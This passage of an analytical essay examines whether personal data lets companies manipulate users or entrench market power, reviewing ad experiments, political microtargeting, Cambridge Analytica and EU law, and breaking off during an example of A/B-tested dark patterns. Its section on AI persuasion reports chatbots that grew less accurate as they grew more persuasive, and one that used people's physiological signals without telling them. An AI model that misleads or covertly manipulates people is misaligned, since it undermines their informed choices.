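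Dana can still check Ridge's own website. If the boots cost $140 there, Ridge cannot charge her $160 through the ad, even if the platform's data suggests she would pay it. Ridge therefore has a reason to raise the price on its website. Bergemann and Bonatti find that as more people use the platform, prices rise both on and off it, which offsets some or all of what users gain from better matches. *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (2023) reaches a related result for ad auctions. Under the auction design that is best for the platform, sellers' online advertising costs raise the prices they charge off the platform, so people who never use it can also pay more.

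The platform could lower prices by also showing unpaid links to every seller's outside offers, because sellers would then have to compete. In the model, it prefers not to, because its fees would fall. Users would also be better off if sellers could aim ads only at groups of similar people. Bergemann and Bonatti take the platform's monopoly as given, so their model explains how a dominant company profits from data but not how it became dominant.

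### Data as a price

Dana pays nothing to use Facebook, so a regulator looking for an excessive price in dollars will find none. Critics reply that she pays with her data. They also describe privacy as part of a service's quality, so that collecting more data makes the service worse. On either description, a dominant company can overcharge by taking more data than users would accept if they could easily leave. Dana might leave a social network that began tracking her on other websites if her friends were spread across several networks, but she will probably put up with the tracking if they are all on that one.

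This is exploitation, and it can occur even if the company does nothing to shut out rivals. The same conduct can cause both harms, because the extra data may also make the company harder to challenge. Germany's competition authority relied on both when it ruled against Facebook in 2019, and gave them roughly equal weight, according to the commentary *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023).

However, data is hard to treat as a price. Dana has $10 less after spending $10, but she still has her browsing history after Facebook copies it. Someone who likes personalised recommendations may even see more data collection as an improvement. It is also hard to estimate how much data a network would take if it had serious competitors, and nobody can measure the overcharge without that estimate.

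### When one person's data reveals another

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows that data about one person reveals things about others, which drives down the price at which everyone will sell. People may therefore care more about privacy than some economists infer from most users giving their data away for a free service. For the same reason, the price people accept may be a poor measure of the overcharge.

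Their main example has two people. In dollar terms, suppose that knowing all about Dana is worth $10 to a platform, and that she would give up her privacy for $5. Knowing all about her twin sister Maya is also worth $10 to the platform, but Maya has more to fear from exposure and would want $50. If data about one sister revealed nothing about the other, Dana would sell, Maya would refuse, and the sale would create $5 of value.

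But suppose the twins are so alike that data about either reveals almost everything about both. Once either sister sells, the other has hardly any privacy left to protect, so she will sell her own data for almost nothing. The platform gets $20 worth of information nearly free while the sisters lose $55 worth of privacy, a net loss of $35. The low prices make it look as if neither sister cared about her privacy.

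The example assumes that when several outcomes are possible, the platform gets the one it prefers. If the sisters could agree to refuse such low offers, the platform would have to pay Dana her $5, but her data would still expose Maya. The harm also depends on people valuing privacy differently. If both sisters valued their privacy at less than $10, selling all the data would be efficient, although the platform would keep nearly all the gain.

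Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could process each person's data before a platform receives it, removing whatever it reveals about other people. A separate tax for each person could also correct data prices, but they consider this impractical. They find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. Breaking up the largest companies, as Doctorow proposes, would therefore not be enough to protect Maya, because Dana could still sell her own data, including what it reveals about Maya, to a smaller company.

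## The case that both harms are overstated

Critics of manipulation and critics of market power both assume that personal data gives companies unusual power. Sceptics doubt this. They think that targeting mostly helps sellers find willing buyers, and that data is a useful business input, like engineers or shop space. Many of them have worked for the platforms or taken money from them, which is a reason to check their evidence closely, though their arguments can still be right.

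### Finding buyers or creating them

*Can Big Data Protect a Firm from Competition?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2017) describes a shoe retailer that advertises across the web to people who have visited its site. People who see the ads buy more shoes from the retailer than other people, but they were already interested before they saw any ad. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 past visitors buy after seeing the ad, compared with 50 of 10,000 members of the public. The ad seems to have multiplied sales by ten. To measure its effect, the retailer has to withhold the ad from another 10,000 past visitors, chosen at random. If 450 of them buy anyway, the ad caused only 50 of the 500 sales.

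If most targeting works like this, sellers mainly use profiles to learn what people already want. Search ads hardly need a profile. In *The Economics of Network Effects and User Data*, a paper that Google submitted to Australia's competition regulator, Lerner (2019) points out that someone who types "buy TV" has told advertisers most of what they need to know. He also cites an estimate that only 6% of clicks on Google's results go to ads.

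Calo could answer that exploitation often consists of finding people at the right moment. A gambler who has just visited a casino's website is likely to bet even without an ad, but an ad that leads a few more such gamblers to bet can do serious harm despite its small average effect. Doctorow's case against dominant platforms does not depend on whether their ads work.

### Whether people learn and resist

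Varian (2018), who was a full-time employee of Google when he wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization*, says that customers are "not helpless". For example, airlines vary their fares with the departure date, but other companies can work out the pattern and advise travellers when to buy.

The Disruptive Competition Project's *Beyond the Buzz and Assumptions* reports a survey of 10,500 people in 12 European countries. The project belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Two-thirds of respondents said they had encountered dark patterns on no services, or on only one or two in a particular sector. Among people with below-average incomes, 76% had cancelled subscriptions because of deceptive design.

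That also means at least 76% of the poorer respondents had run into deceptive design. People can report only the tricks they noticed, so a survey misses the covert influence that worries Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. People can also learn too late, as with the long-lasting glossy products in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

Sceptics add that relevant ads save people time. Tucker (2018) gives the example of a local furniture shop in *ACCC Digital Platforms Inquiry Submission*, a report Facebook hired her to write. Most people are not looking for furniture at any given time, so an ad shown to everyone wastes the shop's money and annoys most of those who see it. With data, the shop can reach people who are moving house, at a price a small business can afford.

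Meta says that its users and advertisers both suffer without this data. In *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA*, Lamb, a vice president at Meta, writes that Europeans who saw the company's "less personalized ads" were far more likely to close them as irrelevant or repetitive. Lamb adds that these ads led to 61% fewer sales and other actions outside Meta's services.

This seems to conflict with the claim that targeting mostly reaches people who would have bought anyway, since advertisers would then lose few sales without it. Meta's figures cannot resolve the conflict, because they include purchases the ads did not cause. Sceptics can reconcile the two claims by saying that some ads inform people. If Dana had never heard of the small company that makes the best boots for her, an ad that changed what she bought would leave her better off. But in that case, measuring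 how much targeting changes behaviour cannot show whether it manipulates people. Researchers also need to know whether buyers are later glad of their purchases.

### Data as an ordinary input

Lambrecht and Tucker apply a test from business strategy, which holds that a resource gives a company a lasting advantage only if it is valuable, rare, impossible for rivals to copy and without a substitute. They argue that data usually fails at least one part. One company's use of a fact does not stop another from using it, and people leave similar data in many places. A company with no shops could not calculate Target's pregnancy score, but it could buy a list of expectant parents from the credit agency Experian.

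Data also loses value with age, and each addition tends to help less than the one before. In *Antitrust and Regulating Big Data*, Sokol and Comerford (2016) conclude that any advantage from data is short-lived. Both worked with the law firm Wilson Sonsini, though they say no client funded the article. Varian points to ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. The winners' error rates fell for years while the amount of training data stayed the same, so the progress came from better algorithms, hardware and expertise.

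Even rare searches may not favour the leader much. Lerner says that about 15% of the searches Google receives are new to it, and that this share has stayed the same since its early days. Google has no clicks to learn from for these searches, so it depends on engineering, as a rival would. But this argument doesn't cover rare searches that Google has seen before, where extra clicks help most.

Lerner and Varian also object to calling the data feedback loop a "network effect". A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, so a newcomer with better telephones and no subscribers will fail. Search engine users care about the results, not who else uses the engine. A newcomer can improve its results by hiring engineers, indexing more of the web or paying people to rate pages. Varian regards the feedback loop as ordinary "learning by doing", like a factory whose costs fall as it gains experience,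 and he stresses that data produces nothing unless a company invests in using it.

Prüfer and Schottmüller's argument does not depend on a network effect, though. In their model, the smaller firm has less reason to compete because it pays more for each improvement. Sceptics Sokol and Comerford argue that a firm with little data has more reason to compete because it gains more from each new user's data. Both effects can exist in the same market, and theory alone does not determine which is larger.

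### Entrants that started with little data

Most successful internet companies began with little or no data, according to *Competition in markets involving data* (2019) by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research institute that generally opposes stricter competition rules. Lambrecht and Tucker give many examples. Facebook overtook MySpace, and Tinder became a leading dating app although its older rivals knew far more about what people wanted in a partner. WhatsApp had only 55 employees when Facebook bought it for $22 billion.

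Manne and Auer (2024), in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, give ChatGPT as another example of a newcomer overtaking companies with more data. Google and Meta had vast stores of data and more than a decade of AI research, yet OpenAI took the lead in chatbots. Manne and Auer also object in principle to calling data a barrier to entry. They argue that because companies use data to improve their products or cut their prices, calling it a barrier treats competition itself as the problem.

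A list of winners leaves out the companies that failed and those that never started. Some of the winners also relied on an incumbent's data. Tinder let people sign in with their Facebook accounts, and the game Candy Crush Saga, another of Lambrecht and Tucker's examples, showed players how their Facebook friends were doing. Facebook could have withdrawn that access. WhatsApp's sale fits Prüfer and Schottmüller's prediction that a promising newcomer may sell itself to the incumbent. OpenAI trained its early models largely on public text, so its success is weaker evidence about markets where companies need private records of clicks and purchases.

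The Yale economist Judith Chevalier, replying to Varian, agreed that data probably has diminishing returns but thought that exclusive ownership of some data could still give an incumbent a nearly insurmountable advantage. *How Big Data Confers Market Power to Big Tech* argues, against the sceptics, that the ageing of data helps the largest platforms. If old data soon loses its value, a company needs a constant supply of new data, and the platform with the most users has the largest supply.

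### Whether existing law is enough

A competition authority usually begins by defining a market, which means asking what customers would switch to if a price rose. Sokol and Comerford argue that this does not work for personal data, because most platforms use the data to sell ads rather than selling it. They also ask how a regulator could decide how good a search engine should be, since no court requires a company to offer the best product it can. They would leave privacy to consumer and privacy law. They add that making platforms share data could weaken the incentive to invest, and that people's records could go to other companies without their consent.

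*The Big Tech Antitrust Paradox* (2024) replies that people pay for free services with their data, so American courts should treat data as a currency. Sokol and Comerford could say in 2016 that arguments about consumer data had never won a competition case, but Germany's competition authority accepted such an argument against Facebook in 2019. Lawmakers can also avoid the problem of defining markets, as the EU did in the Digital Markets Act.

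Sceptics make a similar argument about manipulation. Hurwitz (2021) argues in *Designing a Pattern, Darkly* that the worst dark patterns almost certainly break existing consumer law, and that authorities should use that law before they write broader rules. ITIF, a Washington think tank, calls the evidence of an unchecked problem thin in *The FTC's Efforts to Label Practices "Dark Patterns"* (2023). Existing law can reach large companies. Manikandan notes that the FTC secured a $2.5 billion settlement from Amazon in September 2025 over allegedly deceptive design.

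But Manikandan also reports the objection that bans on specific practices cannot keep up with new designs. The law professor Lauren Willis would instead require companies to test their designs against standards set by regulators. Hurwitz himself has written that online designs can be "changed, tweaked, updated, and targeted with ease", a line that Mithal and Okoro (2023) quote in *Drawing Lines Around Dark Patterns*. If each customer sees a different version, a regulator may never see the one that caused harm.

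New rules can also protect the large companies they target by burdening smaller competitors more. If compliance costs $500,000 a year, it takes 10% of revenue from a business that earns $5 million, but 0.01% from a platform that earns $5 billion. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by placing the heaviest duties on the largest companies, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does. But small companies cannot expect a complete exemption, because a small data broker can expose a person's secrets as thoroughly as Meta can.

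### What free services are worth

Ads pay for services that people use for free. In a 2019 study, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers estimated what such services are worth to Americans. They offered Facebook users varying sums of money to give up the service for a month, and carried out a random selection of the choices so that people had a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017. For search engines, where the choices were hypothetical, the median was $17,530 a year.

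These figures measure the loss of the whole service. Without tracking, Facebook could still sell contextual ads, and people would keep whatever part of the service that revenue could support. Another company might also provide a similar service while collecting less data.

Some of the value may come from the fear of missing out. In a later experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed. Yet they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included.

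Varian argues that personalised prices can also help people, especially those on low incomes. Suppose a product costs $10 to supply, and one customer would pay up to $100 and another up to $30. A monopolist that has to charge everyone the same price will choose $100 and sell only to the first. If it can set personal prices, it will also sell to the second for $30. But if the second customer would pay up to $60, the best single price is $60, and both customers buy. With personal prices, the first customer would then pay $40 more and the second would pay the same.

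### Who funds the two sides

CCIA funded Lambrecht and Tucker's paper. Lambrecht also lists a grant from Google and consulting for Amazon, Google and Meta in her *Disclosure Statement* (2026). Tucker has consulted for Facebook and other platforms. Manne, Auer and Hurwitz have all held posts at ICLE. Google has listed ICLE and ITIF among the organisations it supports.

Some critics also have backers. *Google Academics Inc*, a report by the Campaign for Accountability, accused Google's lobbyists of promoting research without disclosing that Google had paid for it. Oracle, a Google competitor, has acknowledged funding the group's work on Google. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation founded by eBay's creator, published Fiona Scott Morton and David Dinielli's case against Google's advertising business. NetChoice, a trade group to which Google belongs, replied with *Is Google Search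 an Advertising Goliath?* Doctorow has long worked with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights.

### Seven questions that evidence could answer

The three groups make different predictions about seven questions of fact. Individual authors do not always agree with the rest of their group.

| Question | Critics of manipulation | Critics of market power | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
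| How much does targeting change what people do? | A lot, at least when it reaches people at weak moments | Less than platforms tell advertisers | Little, because it mostly finds people who would have acted anyway |
| Do interfaces and feeds tuned on user data work against users? | Yes, because companies keep whatever exploits biases | Yes, where users have nowhere else to go | Seldom for long, because users notice and leave |
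| Do personalised prices hurt buyers? | Yes, especially buyers who misjudge what a product is worth | Yes, where no rival can undercut the seller | Often not, and poorer buyers may pay less |
| Does more data keep rivals out? | No shared prediction | Yes, especially where rare cases matter | No, because extra data soon stops helping and rivals can get their own |
| Can user consent limit the combining of data? | Rarely, because companies can design the request to get a yes | Only if users have a real alternative | Yes, if the choice is clear, even when refusing means paying |
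| Does sharing or separating a platform's data restore competition? | Perhaps, but sharing lets more companies exploit the data | Yes, if rivals get enough useful data | No, and it discourages investment |
| Do privacy laws strengthen the largest platforms? | Not if authorities enforce them against those platforms | Yes, if they restrict sharing between companies but not within one | Yes, because small firms can least afford to comply |

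## How far targeting changes what people buy, believe and vote for

People who see a targeted ad already differ from everyone else, so comparing their purchases with other people's can greatly exaggerate what the ad achieved. Only a test that randomly withholds the ad from some of the targeted people can reliably measure its effect.

Such tests have to be very large. Suppose 0.5% of people buy boots in a given week without seeing an ad and 0.55% buy after seeing one. That is a 10% rise in sales, which could easily pay for the ad. But to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, the shop needs about 330,000 people in each group. Few academics can afford a test that large, so the best evidence on purchases comes from researchers who work with the platforms.

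### Why a platform's own tests can mislead

Platforms offer advertisers A/B tests, which compare two versions of an ad. Even when the audience is split at random, the platform's software still selects who in each half sees the ad, favouring people likely to respond to that version. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) warns that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of an ad from the effect of who saw it.

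Suppose the boot shop tests a picture of a mountain against a warning about sprained ankles. Keen hikers buy 2% of the time and casual walkers 0.5%, whichever ad they see. The ads are therefore equally effective, but the software learns that hikers like mountains.

| Ad | Keen hikers who see it | Casual walkers who see it | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain | 6,000 | 4,000 | 140 |
| Sprained ankle | 2,000 | 8,000 | 80 |

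The ads work equally well, even though the mountain ad appears to sell 75% more. To find this out, the shop would have to withhold each ad from a random sample of the people the software had picked to see it.

### Matching ads to personality

The best-known evidence for persuasion profiling is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017). Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the team used Likes. A database of personality tests showed that people who liked "Stargate", for example, tended to be introverted. The team then ran two styles of advert for a British beauty retailer, one sociable and one quiet, and showed each to both introverted and extraverted women.

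The campaign reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw an ad that matched their personality were 54% more likely to buy than those who saw a mismatched one (151 purchases per million women, compared with 98), though no more likely to click. In a second campaign, for a crossword app, matched ads led to 31% more installations, almost entirely because of people who prefer the familiar to the new. In a third campaign, which advertised a puzzle game to an introverted audience, 0.37% of those shown a soothing message installed the game, compared with 0.32% of those shown the company's usual message.

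In a 2018 reply, *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that nobody had assigned people to the ads at random. Facebook's software could have shown the matched ads to people who were already more likely to buy, as it did for the mountain picture. Matz and colleagues answered that the software was highly unlikely to explain their results, but their own figures leave some doubt. Among people who prefer the familiar, the matching crossword ad reached 18,210 and the mismatched one only 8,926. An even random split would not produce that gap, though the gap doesn't prove that the two groups differed in other ways. The campaigns also had no group that saw no ad, so Matz and colleagues could not measure how much seeing an ad changed what people did.

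Later research has been less favourable. *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026) combined 41 studies of the two steps involved, predicting personality from online traces and writing messages to suit it. The traces predicted only about 5% of the variation in personality. A company that used this prediction to sort people into introverts and extraverts would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even if an ad sold 50% more to people whose personality it suited, sending ads according to this prediction would raise sales by only about 3% over sending them at random.

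Perla and colleagues also found that tailored messages had a negligible effect on behaviour. Once they allowed for flaws in the studies, the combined effect of the two steps approached zero. This is strong evidence against the idea that advertisers can read people's personalities and use them to control what they buy. It bears less on Calo's concern, which was mostly about people's circumstances, because a company can notice that someone gambles after payday without knowing whether he is introverted.

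### What off-platform data adds

Most commercial targeting uses past purchases to predict who is likely to buy next, rather than trying to match ads to personalities. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) measured what this use of purchase data adds in an experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram.

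Normally a shop's pixel sends Meta data on who bought something, and Meta's software looks for other people likely to buy. For a small share of the traffic, the team made the software look for people likely to click instead. Meta can observe clicks without data from other sites. In both cases, some randomly chosen users saw the runner-up in the ad auction instead of the shop's ad, so the team could count only the customers the ads had brought in.

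With off-platform data, the median advertiser spent $38.16 for each customer it would not have won without ads. Losing the data would raise that cost to $49.93, so $1,000 would win about 20 extra customers instead of 26. Small advertisers would lose the most. Both sides of the dispute can cite these results, since off-platform data made ads more effective, but ads without it still won about three-quarters as many customers.

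The experiment changed only what the software tried to predict, so it did not measure the value of all the personal data Meta holds. The team's earlier conference slides, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers* (2023), note that ad prices might change if every advertiser lost the data at once, and that platforms might invent better methods.

The slides also report that winning a customer who kept buying over the next six months cost 16% more without off-platform data. If the data worked mainly by tricking people into purchases they regretted, it should have produced fewer repeat customers. Wernerfelt and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, and for some products repeat purchases are a poor guide to whether buying was good for the customer. Gamblers return, for example, as do users in Acemoglu and colleagues' model when a product's superficial appeal lasts.

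### Political ads

A campaign can use personal data to decide which argument each voter sees. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), by Ben Tappin and colleagues, tested this in survey experiments on American policy issues. The researchers first showed a set of ads to one group of people and used machine learning to work out which ad suited whom. When all the ads were about the same policy, targeting them was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternative strategies, though the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues tested. Using more than one fact about each person brought no further gain, so a campaign may benefit from targeting without having detailed profiles of voters.

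People in a survey pay more attention to an ad than people scrolling through a feed. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues measured a real campaign in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (2023). An $8.9 million programme showed ads against Donald Trump to voters in five contested states for eight months before the 2020 presidential election, and withheld them from a random group. On average the ads did not change turnout, but they seem to have raised it by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant. In a state with a million of each, those effects would shift the margin by 7,000 votes towards Biden, who won Arizona by 10,457.

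*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For six weeks before the election, Meta removed all political ads from the feeds of some participants, chosen at random. For another Facebook group, it removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as uploaded lists of supporters or records of who had visited their websites. Meta took part in the research but could not block publication.

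In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, Facebook users who kept their political ads saw an average of 23 a week. Removing all political ads had no detectable effect on what people knew, how polarised they were, whom they favoured, whether they voted or how much they donated. Removing only the ads based on campaigns' data had no detectable effect on these outcomes either. People in this second group reported voting for Trump slightly more often, but the result was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, and it did not appear when Meta removed every political ad.

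One reason may be that the campaigns mostly advertised to their own supporters. Of the presidential ads people saw on Facebook, 46% asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. The experiment therefore tested how campaigns advertised in 2020, which differs from the kind of microtargeting critics most fear.

The campaigns may not have wasted their money despite the null result, because online ads are so cheap that a tiny effect can justify them. Allcott and colleagues could rule out only gains of more than 30 net votes per $1,000 spent, well above an earlier estimate of about six for television ads. They also expect that ads could have a larger effect earlier in a campaign or in elections that get less news coverage.

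*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) points out that averages can hide effects on small groups. It concludes that ads designed to discourage particular groups from voting probably worked. Researchers cannot ethically test such ads in experiments, so evidence about them will tend to be less certain than evidence about ordinary campaigning.

### Cambridge Analytica

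Much of the fear of political targeting goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, made a personality quiz that a few hundred thousand Facebook users installed. Facebook let the app collect data about their friends as well, and later estimated that the app might have affected up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data to the consultancy, which advertised its ability to target voters by personality.

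The UK's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, investigated Cambridge Analytica for more than two years and reported to Parliament in October 2020. She found that the company had mostly used common methods and widely available technology. It claimed to hold over 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, but she thought this might be an exaggeration. Some of its own staff doubted that its predictions were accurate. She found that the company had no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries.

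In 2019 the FTC found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the quiz's users, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle wider charges that it had broken an earlier privacy order. Nobody can say how many votes Cambridge Analytica's ads changed, because they were never withheld from a random group of voters. If the consultancy's predictions were about as good as those that Perla and colleagues reviewed, its personality profiles probably contributed very little.

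### When AI does the persuading

Personalised ads used to be limited by the cost of writing them. A chatbot can write a new argument for each person and answer their objections, so it might make better use of personal data.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people for short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents were also given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a person without it.

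That figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to human debaters without it, so it combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% over the human debaters. Adding the data raised them by another 48.7%, which gives the total (1.219 × 1.487). Neither step is statistically significant by itself. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that the second was, because of a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (2026) says that the comparison cannot establish any advantage from personalisation, and that the true effect could be anywhere from a 2.9% fall in the odds to a 127.6% rise. Giving human debaters the same data had no detectable benefit.

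Other papers have cited the 81.2% figure without making clear what it compares. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, by Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), at first correctly mentions the human baseline, but later treats the figure as the gain from personalisation and uses it to calculate how many participants the study needs. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (2026) quotes the increase without stating the baseline.

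A much larger experiment separated the two effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models given only a basic instruction to be persuasive shifted ratings by 8.34 points on average, compared with people who had no such conversation. The team then varied the models and their instructions.

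| Change | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |

Personal data added about a twentieth to the effect of the basic instruction. The data included people's views on the issue and their reasons, and in some versions nine facts such as age and party. No method of using the data added more than a point. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A chatbot can therefore mislead people effectively even when it knows almost nothing about them.

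Smaller studies mostly fit this pattern, though some found a larger role for personal data:

- **Messages matched to psychological profiles.** Matz and other colleagues tested 33 effects of messages written by ChatGPT in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). Thirty pointed in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant, but they concerned attitudes and intentions, which cost people nothing to change.
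- **Donations.** Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, let participants give away a bonus of 10 cents. Appeals written by AI raised slightly more than appeals written by people. Personalisation helped in one of the two experiments, and in the other, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse.
- **Advertisements.** Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, found that people liked AI-written and human-written ads about equally when both matched their personality. When the ads used general techniques, such as appeals to authority or scarcity, people preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time.

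It's less clear that AI persuades better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference. Most of those studies used models that were old by 2026, and several showed people a single message, which is less persuasive than a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues compared conversations in which Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, argued for one side with cards that argued for the same side. The model could change what people did as well as what they believed, and the tasks included committing money. The experiment did not test whether a profile of the person would have made the model more effective.

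Personal data might matter more if it described a person's state during the conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued with people wearing virtual-reality headsets and in some conversations received their heart rate and pupil size. The researchers told participants this only halfway through the session. Over the whole session, people moved towards the chatbot's view in 53% of the conversations in which it had the data and in 26% of the others. But the experiment had only 24 participants. When the chatbot had the data, and only then, the researchers also instructed it to infer the person's mood and adapt its tone, which may explain part of the difference.

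### What short experiments miss

An average effect can be close to zero even when a few people are badly harmed. In a hypothetical experiment, half of 10,000 gamblers see targeted casino ads for a month. One in a hundred of those who see the ads has a gambling problem and loses another $200 because of them. The rest ignore the ads, so the group's average loss rises by $2. If monthly losses typically vary by about $150 from person to person, the margin of error is about $6 either way, and the researchers will report no effect even though 50 people have lost an extra $10,000 between them. A study of problem gamblers alone could find the harm, but researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm to measure it. Platforms could look for it in their own records.

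We also know little from experiments about the effects of years of exposure. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Repeated conversations might strengthen the effect, or people might learn to discount them, as Doctorow expects. The persuaders in these experiments had only a few facts about each person, while a chatbot with memory may be able to use what someone has told it about their worries over months. No public experiment seems to have tested persuasion with that much personal information on a commercial scale.

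Tiny effects can also matter when they reach millions of people. If ads shift the margin by a tenth of a percentage point among five million voters, that is 5,000 votes. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. The effects of opposing campaigns will often cancel out, so the risk is greater when only one side has the money or data, or when the platform itself takes a side.

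### Europe's limits on targeting

The EU has restricted some kinds of targeting before these questions are settled. Its regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Anyone who uses personal data to target political ads online must have collected it from the people concerned, with their explicit consent to this use. The regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or political opinions, and bans targeting people who are more than a year below voting age. Political ads must carry a label and a notice of who paid and whether the ad was targeted. Fines can reach 6% of annual turnover.

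Google and Meta decided to stop selling political ads in the EU before the regulation took full effect, saying the rules were unworkable. Meta's withdrawal also covers ads about social issues, so a charity cannot buy a campaign ad about migration there, even an untargeted one. Parties can still post for free, but the platforms' software determines who sees the posts. If the American results apply in Europe, losing the ads will change few votes in a national election with heavy news coverage. New parties and local candidates, who get less coverage, probably lose more.

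Labels may not protect people much where political ads still run. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), British participants rated political ads as more persuasive when the ads matched their personality. A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), found that matched ads kept an advantage even when people were warned. People can learn to notice targeting. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (2021), Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues had women take a short extraversion test and told them how they scored. These women then correctly judged whether an ad was aimed at their personality 90% of the time, compared with 64% for women who had taken an unrelated test. Describing the trait without giving a score did not help. People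 who notice a targeted ad may also still be persuaded by it.

The Digital Services Act covers commercial ads as well. Article 26(3) bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, and Article 28(2) bans them from showing any ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. In June 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by their LinkedIn groups. Campaigners had complained that group membership could reveal sensitive data such as religion or sexual orientation, and the Commission had asked the company for information.

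Both articles leave gaps. Personality, loneliness and impulsiveness are not on the list of sensitive data, so a platform may still be able to use them to target ads. The proposed Digital Fairness Act also has a rule on profiled ads, however. The ban on profiling minors depends on the platform knowing who is a minor, and the law does not require the platform to collect more data to find out.

Article 5 of the AI Act comes closest to banning manipulation itself. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only to practices that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and the law's preamble says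 that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

It is hard to prove that this threshold has been met. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measured only mild effects, because causing participants real harm would be indefensible. A regulator would probably have to rely on a company's internal records, or on complaints from people who may not know that anything influenced them. Regulators have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover since August 2025, but several member states were late in naming the authorities responsible, and no fine for manipulation under Article 5 appears to have been made public.

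## Whether interfaces and feeds tuned on user data work against users

A company can exploit a weakness that most people share without profiling any individual user. It only needs a record of what millions of users did when it changed what was on the screen. Tailoring messages to individuals added little in most persuasion experiments, but a company can also adjust a single design until it works on its users as a whole.

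### How testing can produce a dark pattern nobody designed

Suppose the boot shop sells membership of a delivery club. Its designers show each of two versions of the sign-up page to 100,000 randomly chosen visitors and keep the version that brings in more members. They run three such tests in a row, each of a new change to the page.

| Page kept after each test | Sign-ups | Members who meant to join |
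|---|---|---|
| Starting page, with equal "Join" and "No thanks" buttons | 2,000 | 1,950 |
| "Join" in a bright colour | 2,400 | 2,050 |
| "No thanks" as a small grey link | 3,000 | 2,050 |
| Price moved below the buttons | 3,800 | 2,050 |

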